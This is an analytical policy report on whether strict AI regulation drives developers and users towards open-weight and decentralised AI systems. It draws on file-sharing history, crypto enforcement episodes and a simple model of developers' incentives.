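# Does regulating AI developers push them towards open-weight and decentralised systems?

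## What makes an AI system easy or hard to shut down?

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. One objection is that strict rules may backfire by driving developers and users to AI that no authority can easily switch off, namely models that anyone can download and networks of privately owned machines with no company in charge. People who make this objection usually point to cryptocurrency, where they say pressure on companies produced trading systems without operators. This shift of activity from a form that a rule covers to one that it doesn't is called displacement.

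Several things could count as displacement. A developer might publish a model it would otherwise have kept private. A user might drop a paid service for a downloaded model. An investor might put money into decentralised projects instead of ordinary AI companies, and a country might try to attract developers who dislike the rules elsewhere. These moves have different causes, and evidence for one is at best weak evidence for the others.

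How much any of them would matter depends on who can stop an AI system once it is running. To end an activity, a government needs a chokepoint, meaning a person, company or physical thing that the activity depends on and the government can reach. Some ways of running AI have an obvious chokepoint, while others have hardly any.

### How developers make and release a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between layers of nodes. Data passes through these layers, and training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs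 hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model is stored as a set of files, and anyone who has those files and enough hardware can run it.

Shutting down an AI system can mean stopping its training, stopping its use, or destroying the model. Stopping a training run means interrupting one long and expensive project, and if the order comes early enough, the finished model never exists. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains that one answer takes far less computation than training did, though a popular service can use more in total over its life. A service also runs many copies of the model at once, possibly in different places, and stopping inference means finding every copy that somebody is running. Getting rid of the model altogether means destroying every copy of the weights, including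 those nobody is using.

Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a website, app or API (a channel through which other software sends requests) run by the developer or a partner. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders can run and alter these models but can't rebuild them from scratch. This hardly matters for a shutdown, because the weights are all that anyone needs to keep a model running.

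A developer can release the weights of a hosted model at any time but cannot take them back once they are published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk from open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They describe how GLM-5.3 was released in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then wider access followed through an API, and the full weights came out last. Until that final step, the developer could still have cancelled the release.

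### Four arrangements, from easiest to hardest to stop

A model is easiest to shut down when its developer hosts it. A shutdown order then has to reach only that company and any partners that serve the model for it. The company can cut off a single user, restrict a feature, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model entirely. The US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in this way in June 2026. The company keeps the weights, so it can restore the service later. This control lasts only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. If they were stolen, the model would become closer to a published one.

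The next category is open-weight models that run on commercial cloud hosts. Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by paying a company that runs the weights on its own servers, and the experience is much like using a hosted model. A government can order these companies, or the data centres that rent machines to them, to stop running a model. It can also order a repository such as Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models, to remove the files. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that governments can intervene here because running a model at scale takes specialised chips that usually sit in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford. But these orders don't affect hosts outside the government's reach or copies that people have already downloaded. They could make a model slower, more expensive or less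 convenient to use in one country without eliminating it.

The original developer can do little at this stage. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the model's legal "provider". The law therefore still applies to the company, but the company cannot switch off copies that other people hold. It can issue a corrected version, which they may not install. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

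Published weights running on a user's own machines are even harder to shut down. The authorities could order only the user to stop, and they would first have to learn that the user exists. A local copy can work without an internet connection, so there may be no traffic to observe and no account to close. Seizing one machine does not affect the other copies. However, Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or modify, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors. Among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. A laptop can run the small ones. A shutdown order that reached every data centre but no private home would therefore still remove most people's access to the biggest models, but a company or criminal group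 with its own servers could keep running them.

The hardest arrangement to stop would be a network of independent machines whose owners jointly run or train a model. In the fully peer-to-peer design that Kryś and colleagues describe, no central server assigns work. New machines join without permission, other machines check their contributions by cryptographic proof, and if one machine drops out, the rest reorganise and carry on. A government could order individual owners to disconnect or take action against the people who write the software, but the network would keep running on the remaining machines. The owners would also hold some or all of the weights, so shutting down the network would not necessarily eliminate the model.

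Kryś and colleagues point out, however, that as of mid-2025 no training network had become fully decentralised. Such projects still tended to depend on a server that combines everyone's work, or on an organisation that assigns tasks and monitors the machines. Either is a chokepoint. If a network cannot run without a particular company, a court can act against that company even when the network has thousands of owners.

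### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy discussions often mix up two ways of training a model in more than one place. In distributed training, one organisation spreads the work across several sites that it controls, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Developers do this mostly because of electricity. The largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts by 2025, and it is easier to find that much power at several sites than at one. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute machines, usually over the ordinary internet. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights that the start-up Prime Intellect trained using contributors' chips on different continents.

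Kryś and colleagues proposed these terms because distributed and decentralised training both rely on new methods that need much less communication between chips, but they have different consequences for government. Distributed training uses more buildings but still involves only one company, so a regulator who could order OpenAI to stop a run in one data centre could order it to stop a run in five. With decentralised training, there may be no one organisation that a regulator can order to stop the run.

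INTELLECT-1 only loosely fits the paper's definition of decentralised training, however. The paper defines it as training with no central coordinating entity, but Prime Intellect organised the run, and the paper itself reports that nobody had yet achieved full decentralisation. It is safer to treat ownership of the machines and control of the run separately, because INTELLECT-1 spread ownership widely but control much less. Running a finished model on a decentralised inference network, which is made up of independent machines, is a different task from training one, and progress on either does not guarantee progress on the other.

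### The crypto terms

Kryś and colleagues liken the peer-to-peer design to Ethereum, which is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many independent computers each store and extend under common rules, so that no single owner can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Some smart contracts have an administrator who can pause or change them. If a contract has no administrator, nobody can alter or remove it, including the people who wrote it. Crypto exchanges illustrate the difference. A centralised exchange, such as Coinbase, is a company that holds its customers' assets and runs the trading between them, so a court can order it to freeze an account, as it could a bank. On a decentralised exchange, such as Uniswap, smart contracts carry out the trades and users keep their own assets. No company holds those assets, so none can freeze them, although a company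 may well run the website through which most people reach the contracts.

The comparison with AI is limited because a blockchain can keep running on cheap, ordinary computers, but a leading AI model so far cannot. The computers that maintain Ethereum all repeat the same fairly light calculations, while a large AI model needs expensive chips for every answer it gives.

### The main kinds of rule

AI rules differ in what they demand and in whom they bind. The main kinds, with examples, are these:

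- Compute thresholds switch other duties on. They are quantities of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In the EU AI Act, under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class with "systemic risk". California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, sets its line for a "frontier model" at 10^26, as the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows.
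- Testing rules require checks before release. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or at release, but they need no one's approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked on November 30, 2026 for a federal law under which a regulator could block a dangerous model, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).
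- Export controls restrict what may go abroad or to foreigners. They can cover chips and also models: the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to pick out "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe. The government dropped that framework in May 2025, but export controls were the basis for its June 2026 order against Anthropic.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes. SB 53 does not do this, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Its penalties are for breaches of its own duties.
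- Shutdown orders require someone to withdraw a model or stop running it. The EU's AI Office has had the power to order recalls since August 2, 2026.

Any of these kinds of rules may exempt some class of models or developers, and models with published weights are a common candidate.

### What a compute threshold takes for granted

Lawmakers chose training computation as a trigger because it is measurable, developers can estimate it in advance, and it roughly tracks what a model can do. It now tracks capability less closely. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53 unless California's method of counting, which adds later fine-tuning to the original run, puts them over the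 threshold. The Commission must amend its own threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and a California agency must review the state's definitions every year.

Neither threshold depends on where the training happens. The EU figure is cumulative, so a developer who splits one run among five data centres owes the same duties. Location matters for enforcement, though, because somebody has to know the total compute and the authorities have to be able to find that person. This is easy when one company trains a model in an enormous building full of chips. It is harder when a developer who wants to hide rents smaller amounts of compute from several cloud providers, none of which sees the whole run, a tactic that Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves an outside observer little traffic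 to notice.

Legal definitions of an AI developer can also be hard to apply to decentralised training. Under the EU Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. When a consortium builds a model, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These definitions fit a network with a company at its centre. If a network had no coordinator, it would be hard to say who must notify the Commission, and there might be no revenue to count towards SB 53's threshold.

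## Why might strict rules push developers towards open or decentralised systems?

If a law binds whoever runs an AI system, a system that nobody runs has an advantage. The claim that strict rules backfire starts there and needs five premises to reach a conclusion about policy:

1. Rules on advanced AI work through an operator, meaning a person or company that a government can identify and give orders to.
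2. Stricter rules make it more expensive to be an operator, because of the work of complying, the fines for failing to, or the risk of a sudden shutdown order.
3. Some ways of making and running AI have no operator, or none that a government can easily reach, and they work well enough to replace the ordinary ways.
4. Enough people switch to them because of the extra cost.
5. The AI they switch to is harder to govern than the AI they left.

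If all five hold, then past some point a stricter rule leaves a government with less control than a milder one would have.

Few people would dispute that rules need somebody to obey them, or that obeying them is a burden. The claim about substitutes is harder to support. A network can lack an operator and still be too slow to attract users, and people can switch to a good substitute for reasons unrelated to rules. The last premise also matters more than it may seem, because the conclusion depends on comparing all AI under a strict rule with all AI under a milder one. Suppose a strict rule makes nine developers more careful and drives a tenth to publish its model. Whether the government has gained or lost control depends largely on what the tenth developer's model can do.

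Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes the argument bluntly. The policy writer Dean Ball published this newsletter essay after California's governor vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, in autumn 2024. Ball expected something like the War on Drugs, with policymakers driving much of AI development "into the dark" and ending up with less control than before. For example, a rule might make data centres check the identity of any customer who rents enough computing power to train a large model. Such a rule invites compute structuring, in which a developer splits a training run among three or four data centres to stay below the threshold at each. Ball worried mainly that someone other than OpenAI or its main rivals would do this, though he was unsure whether the technique would work across data centres with different owners. INTELLECT-1 has since shown that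 it can, at least for a fairly small model.

### Who might move

A developer can move towards open or decentralised systems in several ways. It can publish its weights, though regulators can still identify and locate the company. It can split a training run among data centres, which hides the size of the project. It can also train on machines that outsiders own, which might eventually leave no operator.

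None of these moves is proof that a rule caused it. Developers already split training runs to find enough electricity, and Hyperdimensional points out that universities with a few hundred chips each would gain by pooling them. US export controls restrict Chinese developers' supply of chips, which gives them a further reason to get more out of the ones they have. Those controls do affect how developers train, but because they create a shortage, not because developers are trying to stop being operators.

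*AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of AI that runs on people's own computers, gives many reasons for switching to a downloaded model, most of which have little to do with regulation. Researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports without sending patients' data to an outside company. Lawyers worry that they could lose legal privilege over their dealings with clients if a provider keeps logs. Other users fear that a provider will raise its prices or discontinue a model, or are tired of hosted models refusing legitimate requests. Regulation could add to some of these complaints if it led providers to refuse more requests or demand proof of identity. Some users would then leave because of the law, but it would be hard to tell them apart from users who left over the price.

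Investors can move very quickly, but their trades may change very little. Many decentralised AI projects issue a token, a digital asset that people can trade. Buying a token from another holder gives the project no new money, and a rising price doesn't show that anyone is training or using a model on the network. The sums are also modest by industry standards. All AI-related tokens together were worth about $22 billion, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's private valuation, according to *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, a June 2026 article in the crypto news outlet The Defiant.

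When a company moves to a country with looser rules, the first country loses control of it, but the company is still an operator that its new host can regulate. Relocation is a problem of competition between governments, and it would exist even if every model stayed on its developer's own servers.

### Why they might do it

Developers who move to open or decentralised systems because of a rule could be trying to avoid a duty, such as testing a model before release. They could also be protecting themselves against arbitrary orders, or objecting on principle to a few companies or governments controlling AI.

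These motives call for different responses. Lighter duties might keep a developer that wants to save on compliance, but they would do little to reassure one that fears a sudden order. A strict law with clear procedures and a right of appeal might reassure that developer more than a mild law that leaves everything to an official's discretion, because the developer could better predict what the government would do. People who act on principle may leave whatever the rules are, so relaxing the rules might not keep them.

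After the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026, crypto founders and investors stressed insurance as a motive for turning to open or decentralised systems, in comments collected by The Defiant. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund invests in start-ups that train models on scattered machines, said that people have access to AI "at the pleasure of big private companies" and at "the whim of the government". Illia Polosukhin, who co-founded NEAR and wants to run AI on a network of independent machines, called the order "a very bad precedent for internet overall". NEAR's token was then worth about $2.9 billion in total. Erik Voorhees, who founded an AI app marketed on privacy, wrote, "There's a reason we built Venice." Grayscale, an asset manager that sells crypto funds, recommended a decentralised network called Bittensor to its clients as an alternative.

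All of them stood to gain if customers and investors agreed. They may still be right about the danger, but their statements are poor evidence that anyone outside their industry will move. Two other crypto figures in the same article were more doubtful, and their views deserve extra weight because they went against their own business interests. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded a crypto data firm, said the gap in quality between decentralised models and those of the leading companies had widened. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the venture firm Dragonfly, expected crypto to help people run existing open-weight models privately and cheaply, but he did not think the economics yet supported training leading models on decentralised networks.

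Objections based on principle are easier to see in technical work. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) object that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". They propose dividing a model into blocks so that someone with a consumer graphics card could train one block without holding the rest. Both work for Spheroid Labs, the company behind the method, so they also have a commercial interest. But the control they object to comes from the price of data centres, so they would have the same complaint if there were no AI laws.

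### The file-sharing precedent

People were designing software to get around laws long before anyone worried about AI regulation. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) compares programmers who do this to tax lawyers, since both look for gaps between a law's goals and its practical reach. People who dislike a law can try to change it or avoid it. Changing it takes organisation, because everyone benefits from a repeal whether or not they contributed to the campaign, whereas people can avoid a law without organising because each person keeps the benefit of their own effort.

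Wu illustrates this with a driver who would gain $50 by speeding. He faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine, an expected cost of $100, so he obeys the limit. If he can get a perfect radar detector for $40, he buys it, speeds, and ends up $10 better off. A lower speed limit would make the detector worth more to him, and a cheaper detector would sell even if the limit were hardly a burden. Lobbying to repeal the limit would cost $100,000, which no single driver would pay, although 100,000 drivers could do it for a dollar each if someone managed to organise them. Wu concludes that groups tend to lobby if they are organised and to avoid the law if they are scattered.

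Copyright law was unusually easy to avoid because it relied on gatekeepers. For most of its history, only publishers, record companies and similar businesses could copy works in bulk, so copyright owners sued those businesses and left ordinary people alone. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers but kept the index of songs on its own servers. Record companies sued that December. In 2001 an appeal court found that Napster could block users who offered infringing files, and the company switched off its servers that July.

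Other programmers built systems without Napster's central index. Two of them wrote Gnutella in two weeks and released it in March 2000. Users' computers passed searches to one another with no central server, which hurt performance. When Napster users rushed to Gnutella that July, the network crashed and stayed unusable for more than a month. FastTrack, the system behind KaZaA, was a compromise that gave much of the work Napster's servers had done to the computers of users with the fastest connections. By late 2001 it had between two and four million people online at any time. KaZaA's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, which Wu describes as known for having no copyright law.

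File sharing survived the lawsuits against the companies that supplied the software. Giblin (2012), in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities*, recounts how copyright owners eventually won every major case against these companies and then gave up suing them. She counted 2,180 file-sharing projects on SourceForge, a library of free software, in October 2007 and 3,502 in December 2008. In her view, the courts helped cause this growth. The Napster ruling tied liability to control, which gave programmers a reason to build systems they couldn't control. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made companies liable if they encouraged infringement, but that did little to stop programmers who didn't encourage it.

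This is good evidence that a campaign against operators can succeed in court and still fail in its purpose, but weaker evidence that the campaign caused the growth in file sharing. Gnutella and FastTrack both appeared in 2000, before the appeal court ruled, so their first designs can't have been a response to that ruling, though they could have been a response to the lawsuit. Giblin acknowledges that no reliable figures exist for the number of programs from Napster onwards, and her own count begins two years after the Supreme Court's decision. BitTorrent, the most successful system, came from a programmer who wanted to help music fans exchange very large files legally. People would probably have built some of these systems even if nobody had sued Napster.

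Designing a program to avoid liability didn't always protect its developer either. The creator of another program, Aimster, encrypted his users' traffic so that he could say he didn't know what they were sharing. An appeal court treated this as wilful blindness and upheld an order against him.

How far the precedent applies to AI depends largely on cost. Giblin argues that copyright law rested on the assumptions that any technology for mass copying would be expensive to develop, and that its makers would want a profit and keep their methods secret. None of this had to be true of software. Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, wrote a working file-sharing program in 15 lines of code, and someone else soon wrote one in six.

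Training a leading AI model is expensive, and whoever pays for it usually wants some return. Changing a published model can cost very little. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites a group that removed nearly all the safety training from models with 70 billion weights for under $200. File sharing is therefore a reasonable guide to what people will do with published models, but a poor guide to who will make the next leading model.

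Wu thought that few areas of law were as vulnerable as copyright, which relied on gatekeepers and lacked public support. In a 2000 survey, 78% of people who downloaded music did not think of it as stealing. Running a downloaded AI model is normally legal, so users hardly need to justify it. Wu also noticed that file sharers depended on everyone else continuing to buy music, because those sales paid for new songs. Local AI similarly depends on somebody else's expensive training runs, because developers improve many small models by training them on the answers of larger ones, a technique called distillation. If strict rules shut down the big developers, this source of improvement would shrink.

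### A developer's choice in numbers

A calculation like the one about the radar detector shows which developers would have reason to publish their weights. All the numbers here are invented. Hosting a model brings the developer an income of H a year. In any year there is a chance p that the government orders a shutdown, which would cost the developer L. Publishing the weights instead would bring in O, perhaps from consulting or from customised versions. A developer that cares only about its expected income keeps hosting as long as

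H − pL > O

and switches when p rises above (H − O) / L.

If O is $15 million and L is $60 million, a firm with H = $20 million gives up $5 million by publishing, so it switches once p exceeds 5/60, or 8.3%. A firm with H = $100 million never switches, because publishing would cost it $85 million and even a certain shutdown would cost it $60 million.

That "never" comes from assuming that both firms would lose the same amount, which isn't very realistic. A company with more customers probably has more to lose from a shutdown. The last column of this table makes the loss three times the hosting income:

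| Hosting income (H) | Chance of an order at which the firm switches, if L = 60 | The same, if L = 3 × H |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 40 | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| 100 | never | 28.3% |

The richer firm still holds out for longer, but it can now be pushed to switch too. The switching point in the last column stays below one third however large H becomes.

The formula covers only the fear of an order, but it can be extended to the other motives. Suppose a new duty costs every host 6 a year and does not apply to developers who publish. The small firm's income from hosting falls from 20 to 14, which is less than it could earn by publishing, so it switches even if p is zero. The large firm has no reason to switch. An owner who valued openness at 6 a year would publish the small firm's model even with no rule in place.

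Some developers would lobby instead. Suppose p is 20%, L is 60 for both firms, and a campaign costing 8 would certainly remove the risk of an order. The small firm can expect 8 from hosting, 12 from lobbying and 15 from publishing, so it publishes. The large firm can expect 88, 92 and 15 respectively, so it lobbies. Wu distinguished organised groups from scattered ones, but a single company with enough at stake can pay for a campaign by itself.

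The calculation also assumes that a developer who publishes its weights no longer risks a penalty, but often it still does. In the EU, for instance, the developer remains the legal provider. If publishing carried an expected penalty of 5, the small firm would keep hosting until p reached 16.7%, twice the earlier figure. How far a rule encourages publication therefore depends partly on whether it exempts published weights.

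A developer that is unsure about p also has a reason to wait before publishing its model, because it can't undo publication and can still publish later. But it can't wait until it is ordered to withdraw the model, because the order would presumably forbid publishing it too.

On these assumptions, the developers most likely to move are those that earn little from hosting or a lot from openness. The companies with the largest hosted services would mostly stay and argue with the government. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on high-revenue developers, which tend to have the least reason to leave. But a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. In mid-2025 *AI Goes Off the Grid* put models that run on local hardware only a few months behind the best proprietary ones. A developer with a very small hosting business could therefore publish a model that governments would strongly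 prefer it kept private.

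## Did crypto firms and users decentralise when regulators pressed them?

The usual examples of displacement in crypto are China's 2021 bans on crypto trading and Bitcoin mining, and the 2023 American lawsuits against Binance and Coinbase. A striking change in the figures followed each within days or months. It is less clear whether these changes lasted, or whether the people who moved went to a system without an operator or to a company in another country.

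### China's trading bans

China banned crypto trading in stages. In 2017 it closed domestic exchanges and banned initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling new tokens to the public. In September 2021 it outlawed crypto transactions generally, including those that foreign exchanges carried out for people in China.

News reports after China's 2021 ban described a rush to decentralised exchanges. One of them, dYdX, briefly handled more trading in a day than Coinbase. Nobody can say how much of this came from China, because blockchain addresses don't show a trader's nationality. dYdX had also recently started paying users in its own new token, which gave people everywhere a reason to trade there. Its volumes also looked large beside Coinbase's because it offered derivatives, which let traders bet on a coin's price with borrowed money, while Coinbase mainly offered spot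 trading (buying and selling the coins themselves).

A year later, decentralised exchanges still handled a small share of spot trading. Contrary Research's *Uniswap Labs* puts it at 18.2% in October 2022, and Ding, Ding and Lin (2025), in *From CeFi to DeFi*, put it at about 10% around the end of that year. Such estimates differ because analysts count different exchanges, and neither figure separates out Chinese users.

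Researchers know more about the 2017 ban. Dufouleur's review of earlier studies in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (2026) reports that Borri and Shakhnov found the ban substantially reduced trading inside China and affected volumes and prices in other countries. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Regulation Won’t Harm Cryptocurrencies*, the legal scholar Brian Feinstein says that traders left China for other markets, and that those who stayed could get around the restrictions fairly easily with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Uniswap did not launch until late 2018, so most of the traders who left in 2017 probably went to centralised exchanges abroad. The 2021 ban tried to close that route too. A study by Griffith and Clancey-Shang, also in Dufouleur's review, found that it caused a lasting fall in crypto prices and liquidity (how easily people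 can trade without moving the price).

### The suits against Binance and Coinbase

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, on June 5, 2023 and Coinbase the next day. Trading on decentralised exchanges rose 88% in the 24 hours after the Binance suit, according to CryptoSlate's *Decentralized exchange trading volume grows 88% following SEC lawsuits*. Other reports put the rise at 41% on Uniswap, one of those exchanges.

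The starting point makes these rises look bigger than they were. Kitco News' *DEX trading volumes soar as traders flee Coinbase and Binance* (2023) measured from Sunday, June 4, when decentralised exchanges handled $1.2 billion. Crypto trading tends to be lighter at weekends. Bad news also makes people trade more everywhere, as holders rush to sell.

The monthly figures below look very different. They come from CCData's *Exchange Review* (2023), CoinDesk's *Binance’s Market Share Fell Further in June* (2023) and data from the analytics firm CoinGecko that Binance reposted on its website.

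| | May 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot trading on centralised exchanges | about $494bn | $575bn |
| Uniswap | $32.9bn | $29.5bn |
| Curve (decentralised) | about $3.0bn | $5.2bn |
| PancakeSwap (decentralised) | $6.1bn | $4.3bn |
| Dodo (decentralised) | $2.0bn | $3.3bn |
| Binance's share of centralised spot trading | 43% | 41.9% |
| Binance.US's share | 1.18% | 0.39% |

In the month of the suits, centralised trading grew by 16.4%, while combined trading on the four largest decentralised exchanges fell by about 4%. There was no general move away from company-run exchanges, although some people traded more on Curve and Dodo. Binance's decline had begun in March, when it stopped offering free trading on its most popular bitcoin pairs.

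The biggest loser was Binance.US, Binance's separate American exchange, which stopped accepting dollar deposits soon after the SEC asked a court to freeze its assets. Its customers could move to Coinbase, although the SEC had sued Coinbase in the same week. CCData found that by early July Coinbase had 61% of bitcoin trading on US-registered exchanges and was on course to gain share for a third month in a row. Evidently many traders cared more about being able to get their money in and out than about whether an exchange was in legal trouble.

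Decentralised exchanges did gain market share over the quarter as a whole. CoinGecko's *2023 Q2 Crypto Industry Report* (2023) put centralised exchanges at 89.1% of spot trading, their first quarter below 90% in a year. But trading volume fell on both kinds of exchange, by 43.2% from the first quarter for spot trading on centralised exchanges and by 30.8% on the ten largest decentralised ones, according to BitPinas' *CoinGecko* (2023). Most of the quarter had also passed before the SEC's lawsuits.

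Similarly, Uniswap overtook Coinbase by losing less business in a bad market. Uniswap handled more spot trading in the second quarter of 2023, $110 billion against Coinbase's $90 billion, but it had already been ahead in the first. Both had shrunk since the end of 2021, Uniswap by about half and Coinbase by 83%, according to figures in Binance's *Decentralized exchange processes $110B in trades during Q2 while Coinbase sees decline* (2023).

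Decentralised finance (DeFi) covers trading, lending and similar services run through smart contracts. The total value of DeFi tokens rose by 16.4% in the second half of June, but the rest of the crypto market rose faster. CoinGecko calculated that DeFi's share of the whole market fell to 3.9%.

Decentralised exchanges did eventually grow a great deal, but after the pressure had eased. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and its case against Binance that May. In June 2025 decentralised spot trading reached a record 29% of the centralised figure, according to The Block's *Centralized exchange spot volume hits 9-month low while DEX usage grows* (2025). Analysts quoted there credited better products, lower fees, a loss of trust in centralised exchanges, and traders chasing free tokens. Ding and colleagues connect the change to President Trump's promotion of crypto. The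 2023 suits could still have had a delayed effect, but if strict rules drive people to decentralised systems, we would not expect a record under a friendlier government.

Neither defendant responded by decentralising. Binance pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case in November 2023 and accepted outside monitors. Coinbase fought in court and became one of the main funders of Fairshake, a political campaign group. Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026) puts spending by crypto groups like Fairshake at $170 million in the 2026 campaign. Coinbase behaved like the large firm in the earlier calculation, which lobbied instead of publishing its model.

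### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the blockchain, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Mining resembles advanced AI more closely than crypto trading does, because both need warehouses of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can find mining sites more easily than people trading on an app.

China's share of the world's mining power was 34.3% in June 2021, shortly after the crackdown began, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It was zero in July and August, 22.3% in September, and 21.1% in January 2022, when the United States had 37.8%. Taken literally, these figures mean that mining in China stopped for two months and then mostly returned.

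CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) argues that Chinese miners hid their location when the ban came in and stopped bothering once it seemed less threatening, rather than leaving the country and coming back. Mining companies sign leases and electricity contracts, and they can't move warehouses full of machines out of a country and back again in a few weeks. The Cambridge team gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their efforts and share the rewards. The pools infer each member's location from its internet address, so a miner who used a VPN would appear to be in another country.

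The Cambridge researchers also think a sudden return is unlikely. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), they note that their map regularly shows mining in Germany and Ireland, where they know of no significant operations. They suggest that many Chinese miners carried on secretly, first behind foreign addresses and later behind Chinese ones. Some used off-grid electricity or split their machines among small sites.

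In their figures, reported mining in China rose from zero in August to 30.5 exahashes per second in September (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle that miners solve). But the shares and totals imply that the whole network grew by only about 16 exahashes per second, from roughly 121 to 137. If all the Chinese machines had just been switched on, mining elsewhere would have had to fall by more than 14 in the same month. A simpler explanation is that about half the "return" was machines that had been running all along under foreign addresses.

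Hiding can't explain everything, though, because many machines did stop. Analysts estimate the network's total power from how quickly miners add blocks, so false addresses don't affect the estimate. It fell to 57 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021, though one-day figures are noisy, and took until late December to return to about 194, close to its level before the ban. Some of the machines that stopped went abroad. Even CoinDesk's article accepts that the more visible companies moved at least part of their operations.

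The ban accelerated a shift that was already under way. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the crackdown, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample covered about 37% of the network and included only four pools. China's share can also fall simply because the rest of the network grows. Its reported mining was almost the same in January 2022 as in June 2021, at about 40 exahashes per second compared with 41.

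The companies that left China were still within reach of other governments. In the United States they clustered in a few places, with Georgia, Texas and Kentucky hosting more than half of the country's mining at the end of 2021. Kazakhstan also attracted many miners and had 18.1% of the network in August 2021. After electricity shortages, its government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered operators, and by January 2022 its share had fallen to 13.2%. The small operators who hid inside China fit the backfire argument better, since they scattered their machines and became harder to find. But they did so under an outright ban, which is much harsher than a duty to register or publish a safety report.

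### What usually happens after a new rule

Famous episodes are a poor guide to how often regulation changes people's behaviour, because people tend to forget rules that had no visible effect. Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, looked for a general pattern across dozens of major government actions, including new licensing systems, money-laundering rules, tax decisions, enforcement cases and court rulings. They examined trading in bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's currency, on 56 exchanges around the world.

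They used event studies, which estimate how much trading would normally take place around a given date and treat any difference from the actual amount as the possible effect of the event. Volume on a country's exchanges should fall below the normal level if a strict new rule there drove traders away, and rise above it if the rule reassured them.

*Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?*, in The Regulatory Review, describes hundreds of versions of an analysis of regulatory action in China, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost no type of action detectably raised or lowered trading in the country that took it, and global volume did not change detectably either. In some versions, global prices fell after some kinds of action, including bans and money-laundering rules.

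The result is more surprising because traders could easily have left. *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) points out that a trader can switch to a foreign exchange without building anything, hiring anyone or moving house. It concludes that governments should not treat the flight of traders as a primary concern when writing crypto rules.

But failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none, because trading volume varies so much that the estimates were often very imprecise. For some of the 23 American events, the data were compatible with both a complete halt in trading and a rise of more than 100%. The lack of any consistent pattern across so many events counts against the backfire argument more than any single estimate does.

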